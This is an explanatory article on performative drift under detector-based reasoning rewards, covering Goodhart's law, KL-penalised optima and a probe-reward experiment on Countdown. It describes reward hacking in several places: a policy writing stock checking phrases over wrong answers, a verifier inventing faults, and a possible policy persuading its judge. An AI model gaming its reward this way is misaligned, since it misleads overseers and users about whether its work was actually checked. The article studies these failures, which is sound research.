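# Performative drift when a reward comes from a detector of reasoning, and adaptive thresholds as a defence

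## What a detector-based reasoning reward is, and what performative drift means

A detector-based reasoning reward is given to a language model during training when an automatic procedure, the detector, recognises a wanted kind of reasoning in the model's text, such as checking a result or backtracking from an error. The detector may be as simple as a count of the word "wait" or as complex as a second language model that reads the whole solution. Developers hope that rewarding text that looks like checking will teach the model to check its work. The model may instead learn to write what the detector recognises without getting better at finding its own mistakes. The detector's scores then become a worse measure of the ability they were supposed to track. This kind of shift is called performative drift, a term from research on predictors that change their own surroundings.

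### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs, and reinforcement learning changes those probabilities.

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two small models on this puzzle. They sampled four attempts per puzzle and gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. An outcome check like this one tests the final answer and ignores how the model reached it. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable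 Reward* (2025) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as training on rule-based checks of this sort.

The scores then have to become changes in probability. In one common method, which Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, set out step by step, the program compares each attempt with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward r and divides by the group's standard deviation:

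a = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If one attempt in four is right and the format bonus is left aside, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the first likelier and the others less likely, and the cycle starts again with fresh samples. (Gandhi and colleagues used a relative of this method, PPO, which compares each attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward.)

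Most such training also includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood at the start. The training program then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where KL is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes each output than the reference does. Gandhi and colleagues set β to 0.001. At that price an output that has become a thousand times likelier since the start costs about 0.007, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. It is a loose leash.

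### Why reward the reasoning at all

A single reward at the end has to supervise every token in the attempt, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies as the main problem with training reasoning this way. On hard problems, even that reward usually provides no signal. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, all four attempts fail 96% of the time. Their rewards are then the same, so every a in the formula above is zero. A detector can still give four wrong attempts different scores. *ExpRL* (2026) used rewards from a judging model to prepare a model for ordinary training on answers, and reports the clearest gains where the model has only a few attempts to find a correct solution.

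*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for not relying on rewards that check only the final answer. Some tasks have no final answer to check, the standard case being a mathematical proof, and a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors. The paper also reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often judge incorrect proofs to be valid.

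Deng and colleagues rewarded brevity to get shorter answers, but found that the model could stop reflecting altogether and lose accuracy on harder problems. They added a reasoning reward to prevent this. Gandhi and colleagues hold that a model that never checks its work or backtracks gives training little to amplify.

### Four kinds of detector

Deng and colleagues' detector is a word count. It counts "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but", treats a tight cluster of them as one occurrence, and divides by the length of the response to get a density D. The reward is

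R = min(0, D / D₀.₂ − 1)

where D₀.₂ is the density below which the lowest 20% of the training data fall. Suppose that value is one reflective word per hundred tokens. A response with one per two hundred loses half a point, a response with none loses a whole point, and a response stuffed with them gains nothing. Other groups have counted words only to measure models, and their lists differ. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) collects several, among them ten words from the DeepSeek-R1 work (including "mistake", "however" and "verify") and five case-sensitive patterns from a project called Open-Reasoner-Zero.

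A prompted language model can look for the behaviour instead of the vocabulary. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count the distinct occurrences of four behaviours in each solution, using a separate question for each behaviour. For checking in Countdown, the prompt included examples such as "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22". They used the counts for measurement and not as a reward. *ExpRL* used a stricter prompt to annotate solutions. It excludes "actually" as filler where no specific claim is corrected, and it marks verification only if the model puts its answer back into the original problem after deriving it. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) uses the quality of the reflection as the reward. A reflection has to judge the previous step truthfully, and it is penalised if it points out an error without proposing a fix.

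A process reward model is trained to score the steps of a solution and not only its end. If a five-step derivation has an error in the third step, a good model would score the first two steps high and the third low, even if a later error cancelled it and the answer came out right. The score for a partial solution should track how likely it is to lead to success. *ExpRL* tested this by sampling 32 continuations of each partial solution, estimating the success rate from them, and comparing it with the judge's score. The verifier that Shao and colleagues trained is similar, but it gives one score to a whole proof: 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. They first trained it to match the scores of human experts, but it could earn full reward by giving the right score while inventing faults that were not in the proof. They had to train a second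 model to check whether the faults were real.

A probe is a detector that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it produces each token, instead of its text. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, fitted a logistic regression to the activations of a small Countdown model at the end of its reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt picked at random, the probe scored the correct one higher about 98% of the time. Probes take little compute to train and run, which makes them attractive as rewards. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one as a reward, after finding that a probe on the last token was already accurate with a hundred training questions.

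All four rest on a distinction between surface form and underlying capability. Surface form is the wording or layout by which a detector recognises a kind of reasoning. The underlying capability is what that form is taken to indicate, here the ability to find and repair one's own errors. A model can write "let me check that" above a line that checks nothing. Some detectors deliberately ignore this distinction. *Latent Reward Steering* (2026) prompts GPT-4o to say whether verification and course correction appear in a solution, and not to judge the final answer except where the text itself tests it against the problem. This is sensible when the detector only describes text, but risky when its output is used as a reward.

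A detector can also miss reasoning that is present. Late in training, one of Gandhi and colleagues' models stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. It was still checking, but a word count would have scored it lower than before. A probe reads activations instead of words, but activations also encode style. Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute their probe's failure as a reward to stylistic features that had correlated with correctness.

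### Performative drift

"Performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that does something, such as "I apologise", which is itself an apology. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) trace the word from there to machine learning, where Perdomo and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for predictions that change what they predict. For example, when a navigation system recommends the fastest road, drivers crowd onto it and it is no longer the fastest. Similarly, a family might buy books after learning that a model of student success counts the books at home. Kehrenberg and colleagues call the student case an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The navigation case is not an instance of it, because the drivers aren't trying to fool anyone.

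The word "drift" comes from work on data streams, where a predictor has to handle cases as they arrive. Concept drift is any change over time in the process that generates the cases. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls the change performative drift if the deployed predictor causes it and intrinsic drift if anything else does. In the paper's notation, performative drift means that the distribution of the next cases, P(Xᵢ₊₁, Yᵢ₊₁), depends on the predictor θᵢ now in use. Its examples of adversarial settings are fraud, spam and malware filters, where people change their behaviour to get past the filter. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2025) gives "prediction-induced drift" as an older name for performative drift.

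The idea applies fairly directly to training. X is the text of an output, Y is whether the reasoning in it is real, the detector is the predictor, and the policy takes the place of the spammers. Spammers have to guess what the filter blocks, and some never try. A training loop scores every sample with the detector and makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so training itself adapts the policy to the detector. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies the same idea to reward models, which are trained to stand in for human judgement. A reward model shapes the policy, which then produces the outputs that the reward model has to score.

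Some changes of this kind do no damage. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, separate a covariate shift, in which only the mix of cases changes, from a concept shift, in which the relation between features and outcome changes too. In an invented example, 30 of 100 outputs contain "wait" before training, and 24 of those 30 contain a real check. If training raises these figures to 90 and 72, the shift is a covariate shift, because 80% of the outputs with "wait" still contain a real check, and the developer gets the extra checking they wanted. If training raises them to 90 and 27, it is a concept shift, because the proportion has fallen to 30%. Both count as performative drift in the data-stream sense. For reasoning rewards, it is more useful to limit the term to changes in a model's outputs that the detector causes and that make the detector's scores less informative.

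The causation required by that definition is hard to establish, because a policy in training changes for many reasons. Gower-Winter and colleagues established it by replacing the predictor's outputs with an arbitrary checkerboard of labels, swapping the labels at intervals, and testing whether the incoming data followed the swaps. The nearest equivalent in a training run is a second run without the detector's reward.

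In everyday speech "performative" means done for show, and the literature on reasoning models also uses it that way. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's written reasoning performative when the model's activations show that it is already confident of its answer but it keeps producing text that reads like deliberation. This was common on easy recall questions and far less so on hard ones. Performative reasoning in this sense is a property of a given text, whatever reward the model was trained on, whereas performative drift is a change over the course of training. A policy can drift without producing any performative reasoning, for instance by dropping phrases that a detector penalises. But if the detector rewards text that looks like reflection, the policy drifts towards performative reasoning.

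### Three things called an adaptive threshold

A threshold is the detector score above which an output earns a reward, or below which it incurs a penalty. D₀.₂ in Deng and colleagues' formula is a fixed threshold, since they computed it from the training data. The term "adaptive threshold" suggests one that changes during training, but people discussing the idea often conflate three different defences.

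In the literal case, the program recomputes the cut-off from the policy's current outputs. In the formula above, D₀.₂ would become the 20th percentile of the latest batch. The detector would still count the same four words, but if the policy came to write "wait" three times as often, the cut-off would rise too, and about a fifth of the outputs would always fall below it.

A controller changes the weight of a penalty rather than the cut-off. This weight is usually β, which sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. The controller measures the current KL divergence, raises β when the divergence is above a target and lowers β when it is below. Gandhi and colleagues, and Yeung and Ramaswamy, kept β at 0.001 throughout. The controller limits how far the policy moves, regardless of which outputs the detector favours.

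Updating the detector takes more work, because it changes what the detector recognises. Shao and colleagues retrained their verifier on the proof generator's newest proofs. To score each proof, they sampled several independent analyses, used further model runs to confirm or reject the faults these reported, and assigned the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported. They gave full marks to proofs with no confirmed faults, and either sent unclear cases to human experts or discarded them. The procedure needed no human labels in the last two rounds. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts a reward model to the policy's current responses during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a similar scheme for agents that operate websites, but lists the robustness of judges under sustained optimisation as an open problem.

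In simulations, Makowski and colleagues took real credit data and let the borrowers' features shift in response to a classifier. Over ten rounds, a classifier that they never retrained fell from about 72% accuracy to 63%, while one that they retrained every round stayed at about 72%. But retraining used the true label of every new case, and each retraining also changed the direction of the drift. This suggests that keeping a reasoning detector accurate would be difficult, because its true label is whether a check on the page was a real check, and that label is hard to get in bulk for fresh outputs.

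## Why training against a detector can favour surface form: the theory

Goodhart's law, as first stated in 1975, is that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. With a reasoning detector, the regularity is that text which looks like checking usually comes from checking. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways for such a regularity to break. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and keeps the states where M is above a cut-off. Here the developer is the regulator, the states are the policy's outputs, G is the amount of real checking in an output, and M is the detector's score.

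### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The regressional variant needs only noise. Suppose a judging model scores how thoroughly a solution checks itself, and its score is the true thoroughness plus a random error. The top-scoring solutions are then partly thorough and partly lucky. If both quantities are independent and normally distributed, a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the split:

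expected gain in G = gain in M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

With equal variances, a solution that scores two points above average is one point better, so the developer always gains something, though less than the score suggests. The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* therefore treats the regressional variant as unavoidable error, separate from the main concern of Goodhart's law. That is reasonable for normal errors, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum with errors whose extreme values are more common than the goal's, and finds that M and G become negatively correlated among the highest values of M. A judge that is usually about right but occasionally gives nonsense a very high score is closer to this second case.

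In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes outputs into a region where nobody has observed the relationship between M and G. An ordinary solution might contain "wait" up to three times, and within that range more uses may well mean more checking, but that gives no information about a solution with forty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that typical outputs avoid this failure and that optimising too hard leads away from them. The relationship can change sharply, which makes the change harder to anticipate than noise.

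The causal variant concerns what produces the score. A model often writes "wait" because it has just computed something that contradicts an earlier line. The contradiction causes the word, so training that makes the word more likely does not help the model find contradictions. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and compare it to a teacher who changes the grades. The metric and the goal can also share a cause. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to reward length, and training against it produces longer answers that are no better. The stylistic features that Yeung and Ramaswamy blame for their probe's failure as a reward are of this type.

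The adversarial variant involves a second agent with its own aims. The standard example, possibly apocryphal, is that the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, if a detector rewards phrases such as "let me verify this", training updates can favour them whether or not any verification follows. This can happen even if the policy has no aims. A more capable policy might work out that a judging model will read its text and write something to persuade it. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of them.

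The causal variant is probably the most troublesome for reasoning detectors, because it can occur without noise or extreme scores. For example, one empty "let me check that" per solution is well within the ordinary range.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Goodhart's law doesn't tell a developer how much imitation to expect. A standard result about KL-penalised rewards does, under simple assumptions. Write R(y) for the reward of output y, π₀ for the reference model and τ for the weight of the KL penalty (β earlier, but the scaling laws below use that letter for something else). Training maximises the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence of the policy π from π₀. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. Differentiate with respect to the probability of each output, with a multiplier λ to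 keep the probabilities summing to 1:

R(y) − τ × (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / τ) / Z

where Z is whatever makes the total equal 1. In words, take each output's starting probability, multiply it by exp(reward/τ), and rescale.

Now suppose a detector gives a reward of 1 to anything that looks like checking and 0 to everything else, with τ = 0.25. The share of outputs that look like checking is multiplied by exp(4), or about 54.6, and the share of the rest by 1. On an easy problem where the model starts with 20% real checking, 5% imitation and 75% neither, the products are 10.9, 2.7 and 0.75. Dividing each by their total, 14.4, gives the new shares. The table adds a hard problem, where real checking is rare at the start.

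| | Real checking | Imitation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, before | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Easy problem, after | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Hard problem, before | 0.1% | 5% | 94.9% |
| Hard problem, after | 1.5% | 73% | 25% |

Training leaves the ratio of real checks to imitations unchanged, at four to one on the easy problem and one to fifty on the hard problem. If a detector rewards both equally, the optimum preserves this ratio, so imitations outnumber real checks wherever the capability for real checking is scarce. Unfortunately, those are also the problems where a reasoning reward looks most attractive.

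The example also shows performative drift. On each problem, the detector is exactly as informative as it was before training. Of the outputs it rewards, 80% contain a real check on the easy problem and 2% on the hard one. But suppose the training set contains equal numbers of each problem. Among all outputs that look like checking, the share that contain a real check then falls from 67% before training to 46% afterwards, because most of the newly rewarded outputs on hard problems are imitations.

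Weakening the penalty doesn't change the odds of real checking against imitation, but it removes everything the detector doesn't reward. At τ = 0.001, the value Gandhi and colleagues used, the policy ends at 2% real checking and 98% imitation on the hard problem. *ARMOR* (2026) explains why the penalty does so little to prevent this. It penalizes the policy for writing text that is unlikely under the reference model, but not directly for dropping other good ways of reasoning. A policy can therefore collapse onto a shortcut with little penalty if the reference model already uses it sometimes.

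### What the example leaves out

Detectors rarely give real and imitated checks the same score. A detector built on stock phrases might give a formulaic imitation 1 and a real check in unusual words 0.9. This difference multiplies the odds in favour of imitation by exp(0.1/τ). The factor is only 1.5 at τ = 0.25, but it is 148 at τ = 0.02, where imitations become 37 times as likely as real checks even on the easy problem. A detector can also favour real checks by scoring them higher. On the hard problem, real checks would need a score advantage of 0.98 to become as likely as imitations at τ = 0.25, but only 0.004 at τ = 0.001. So when the penalty is loose, small differences in score decide whether real or imitated checks dominate.

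Reversing the KL penalty, so that it penalises the model for dropping the reference model's behaviours, slows the highest-reward strategy's takeover but does not prevent it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a sufficient condition for this takeover, based on how far the strategy's reward exceeds every other strategy's. A margin of 19 times the penalty weight is enough to take the strategy from 5% of outputs to 95%, compared with about 6 times under the ordinary penalty.

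Imitation may also be easier to learn. "Let me double-check: yes, that is right" fits any problem, so an update that makes it more likely on one problem probably makes it more likely on the next. A real check needs different numbers every time. It is also longer, so a limit on response length could cut it off. The formula leaves out these effects because it treats every output separately. As related evidence, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length.

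The formula also describes only the policy that training aims for, and training may pass through worse policies on the way or never reach it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a penalty weak enough to allow much improvement is also weak enough to let training reduce the probability of the best responses. The penalty strongly opposes this only after that probability has fallen exponentially. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses causes the effect. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very small models, which choose each token based only on the previous one, with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest. For all eight random starting models, validity approached 1 while the variety of outputs fell towards zero. Rewarding responses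 equally therefore doesn't guarantee that a real network will preserve their relative starting probabilities.

The calculation leaves out one effect that could help the developer. Training on easy problems could teach a skill that carries over to hard ones, so the starting shares need not stay fixed. If this raised the hard problem's share of real checking from 0.1% to 5% and left imitation at 5%, the same reward would produce 43% of each. Experiments are needed to show whether this transfer happens faster than the stock phrase spreads.

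### How the true score rises and falls

The best measurements of a proxy failing under optimisation come from studies of reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues could not afford enough human labels to track real preferences through training, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

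They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. The first sets how fast the score rises and the second how soon it turns. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at log d = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning. According to the formulas, the whole gain has gone by twice the peak distance in the first case and about 2.7 times in the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

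They attribute the shortfall in α mainly to regressional error and the downturn in β mainly to extremal error. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell later and more gently. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they caution that this might depend on their training settings. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on training from human feedback, Lambert says instead that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance, but he gives no data.

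Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised policy earns a high proxy score on new prompts too, because it has become better at what the proxy measures. A developer who tests a policy on new problems but scores it with the same detector will therefore miss the over-optimisation.

The curves date from 2022 and come from models in the GPT-3 family, but later work supports their general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length, the best-known surface feature of preferred answers, did not fix the over-optimisation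 and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far the amount of training data limits the gain. If a proxy has learned from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL distance of K, their theorem says that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of the true reward and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log M, further movement cannot raise the bound. They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best gold gain followed √log M with an R² of 0.992. A plain log M did almost as well at 0.990, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact curve. If the gain were simply proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons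 to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%. The study trained no policies. It selected among samples or reweighted them by the exponential formula above, so it tests the destination and leaves the road open.

None of the three studies used a detector of reasoning. The analogy is fairly close for process reward models and trained classifiers, which also learn from labelled examples. It is weaker for a word count, because more data would not improve it.

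### Stopping before the fall

If the true score rises and then falls, the obvious remedy is to stop training at the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows when a developer can guarantee this. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The achievable policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space.

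In an invented example, a policy can fill its spare text with real checks, r, or empty phrases, e, both measured as fractions of the available space, so r + e cannot exceed 1. The developer wants a high r, but the detector's score is r + 2e because empty phrases match its patterns better. Starting from 0.1 of each, the fastest way to raise the score is to increase both, with e growing twice as fast. When the space is full, r has risen to 0.37. After that, the policy can only raise its score by replacing real checks with empty phrases, and r falls to zero.

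Under Karwowski and colleagues' rule, the developer stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below a stopping level. This level is sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's reward vector, where θ is the largest angle the developer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. In the example, the gain per unit of distance drops from 2.24 to 0.71 when the room fills up. Setting θ to the true angle, 63°, gives a stopping level of 2.0, so training stops at the peak. A developer who had assumed an angle of at most 15° would have a stopping level of 0.58 and would continue until no real checks were left.

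In experiments on small grid worlds and randomly generated decision problems, the true score rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might start to fall. For a reasoning detector, choosing θ would be the hard part. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from a costly but trustworthy evaluation such as expert judgement, which here would mean people deciding whether the checks in a sample of outputs are real. Their rule also needs the policy's position in the space of behaviours, which they say may be resource-intensive and noisy to estimate. They did not test the rule on language models.

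### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Early stopping would be unnecessary if no policy could exploit the detector. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, and as unhackable otherwise.

Suppose one policy always does a real check, one always imitates a check, and one never does either. The detector from the worked example gives them scores of 1, 1 and 0, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. This pair of rewards is unhackable over the three policies, because no switch between them raises the detector's score and lowers the true reward. Switching from real to imitated checking leaves the detector's score unchanged. The pair becomes hackable once policies can mix these behaviours. A policy that does a real check half the time and otherwise nothing gets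 0.5 from both rewards. Switching from it to one that imitates a check 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing raises the detector's score to 0.6 and lowers the true reward to 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same holds for only the policies that the proxy rates as nearly optimal, or only those that are nearly deterministic. For any finite list of distinct policies, by contrast, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. Language models sample their tokens and training adjusts the probabilities continuously, so the finite result is of little help, and an unhackable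 detector of reasoning would have to rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

Skalse and colleagues say this standard is arguably too strict. A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either of them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a milder definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. By this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable only if optimising it leaves the policy worse than the reference. If real checking is all that matters, the policies in the table pass this test, since real checking rose on both problems.

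### The case for using an imperfect detector

A developer can accept these results and still reasonably use the detector. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose before it fell, and in about four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' cases it never fell. In the mixed training set of the worked example, the share of outputs with real checking rose from 10% to 39%, even as the detector became less informative.

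The argument for a crude detector is stronger on the hard problem. Real checking rises only from 0.1% to 1.5%, compared with 73% imitation, but that raises the chance of at least one real check in 64 attempts from 6% to 61%. If that check leads to a correct answer, an outcome check can reward it, and real checking then receives more reward than imitation. A crude detector could therefore be useful for getting started, even if nobody would want to keep it as the reward for long.

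The weakness of this argument is that the developer has to know when to stop training. The detector's score keeps rising after real checking has peaked, so it can't show when the peak occurs. The developer needs a separate measure of real checking, which was too expensive to use as the reward. Measuring it occasionally is much cheaper. A few hundred hand-labelled outputs from each saved version of the model would be enough to notice real checking falling from 37% to 20%.

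## Experiments in which the detector's score was the whole reward

The most direct test of these predictions is to reward a policy only for its detector score and measure the correctness of its answers separately. Yeung and Ramaswamy ran this test on Countdown with the probe described earlier. A short program can check every Countdown answer, so nobody has to judge the reasoning to tell whether the policy is getting better or worse.

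### A probe as the only reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, as the policy. They started with a version that had learned from examples how to write out Countdown solutions. Training it for 100 steps with an ordinary outcome check as the reward raised its accuracy from 29% to 55%. They then fitted the probe to the resulting model's activations.

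The probe's 98% success rate at ranking a correct attempt above a wrong one is called an AUROC of 0.98. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe fitted at random points in the middle of the reasoning reached only 0.56. A high AUROC on one set of outputs doesn't guarantee that the probe will stay accurate if the policy starts writing different ones.

The test used the probe's estimate of the probability of correctness as the whole reward for 100 steps. The outcome check still ran, but its results were only logged. Run A started from the outcome-trained model, which the probe had been fitted to. Run B started from the example-trained model, whose outputs were less like those the probe had been fitted on. The table gives average scores from the training logs.

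| Step | Run A, probe | Run A, outcome check | Run B, probe | Run B, outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In run A the two scores stayed close together for about 30 steps. Then the probe's score climbed to nearly 1 and the outcome score fell by 25 points. This resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but the outcome score barely rose before it fell, and its one-point gain at step 20 is too small to mean anything. In run B the probe overrated the example-trained model before training began, and training widened the gap between the scores within 20 steps. The loose KL penalty did not prevent either failure.

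Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that run A fell 31 points, from 55.0% to 23.6%, in a separate evaluation on problems outside the training set. These figures count only the first answer in each output. This is the fairer comparison because the models often went on to write more answers, whereas sampling during training stopped after one.

Accuracy also seems to have fallen further than the training log shows. The outcome check gives 0.1 for an answer that is readable but wrong, and the logged averages appear to include these scores. If every wrong answer received 0.1, a score of 0.57 would mean about 52% correct and a score of 0.32 about 25%, so accuracy in the log would already have fallen by 28 points. With the same correction, run B's final score of 0.17 becomes 7.3%, which is exactly its first-answer accuracy in the separate evaluation.

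### Careful-looking wrong solutions

To find out what the policy had learned to write, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock marker in the reasoning. Four were fixed phrases: "let me", "step by step", "therefore" and "the answer is". The others were numbered steps, sequence words such as "first" and "next", and expressions of success such as "verified", "this works" and "perfect". They gave each of 8,000 outputs per model a score from 0 to 7.

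The share of outputs containing three or more kinds of marker rose from 15% in the outcome-trained model to 100% at the end of run B. The correlation between the marker score and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. The reported figures also imply that about 67% of these marker-heavy outputs were correct in the outcome-trained model, compared with under 8% at the end of run B, which is a concept shift in the sense used earlier.

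Two details weaken the comparison a little. Its baseline is the outcome-trained model rather than the example-trained model that run B started from, so some of the difference may have existed before the probe reward was introduced. Also, once every output has at least three markers, the score has less room to vary, which by itself tends to lower a correlation. Neither detail explains why more than nine in ten outputs were wrong despite containing so much language about checking.

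The solutions themselves are instructive. Given 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, the outcome-trained model answered 97 − 46 + 11, which is right. The run B model announced that it would analyse the problem step by step, started a numbered list with a search for numbers close to 62, and answered

(97 − 11) − (46 − 97)

This uses 97 twice and equals 137. On another problem, with 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. Adding the two brackets, 4 and 21, would have given 25. A real check of the product would have exposed the mistake.

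Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the stylistic confusion mentioned earlier to the probe's training data. The data had no matched examples of correct solutions in a plain style and wrong ones in an orderly style, so the probe had no way to separate style from correctness. They suggest fitting a probe to solutions rewritten in neutral prose, but did not try it. They also did not test their explanation directly by adding the stock phrases to otherwise plain solutions and checking whether the probe's score rose.

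They describe the two runs as opposite exploits, because the run A model wrote many answers per output and the run B model wrote one. It is doubtful that run A's many answers were an exploit, because the probe takes its reading at the end of the reasoning, before the answer, so further answers could hardly have raised the reward.

They also make a more ambitious claim, that training changed what the probe's direction does inside the model. They added this direction to the model's activations and compared the effect on accuracy with that of a random direction. In the outcome-trained model, the difference was between −7 and +2 points. After run A, it was +8 points at one of the three strengths they tried, and they conclude from this that the direction had begun to influence answers. The evidence is thin. Each test used about a hundred problems, and at the highest strength the difference was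 −5 points. Most of the 8-point difference also arose because the random direction lowered accuracy, which was 24% with no intervention, 25% with the probe's direction and 17% with the random one.

### The same probe in other roles

The probe was much more useful when nobody trained against it. For each of 406 held-out problems, the outcome-trained model wrote 16 attempts and the program kept the one with the highest probe score. Accuracy rose from 54.9% for a single attempt to 67.0%. In another test, the program answered only when the probe's score was above 0.86. It answered about half of the problems and got 98% of those right.

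Selection works here because it leaves the policy unchanged, so the probe still scores the kind of output it was fitted to, and 16 attempts are too few to contain many rare outputs that fool it. This protection would weaken with a far larger pool, as the best-of-n formula in the theory predicts.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then tried two ways of giving the probe a limited part in training. The first multiplied the two scores:

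reward = outcome check × probe

A wrong answer now earns at most 0.1, however good it looks to the probe. A correct answer with a mediocre probe score of 0.5 earns 0.5. Stock phrases can still pay, but only when they accompany a correct answer. (The order can flip if a correct answer gets a probe score below 0.1, and paying nothing for wrong answers would remove even that exception.)

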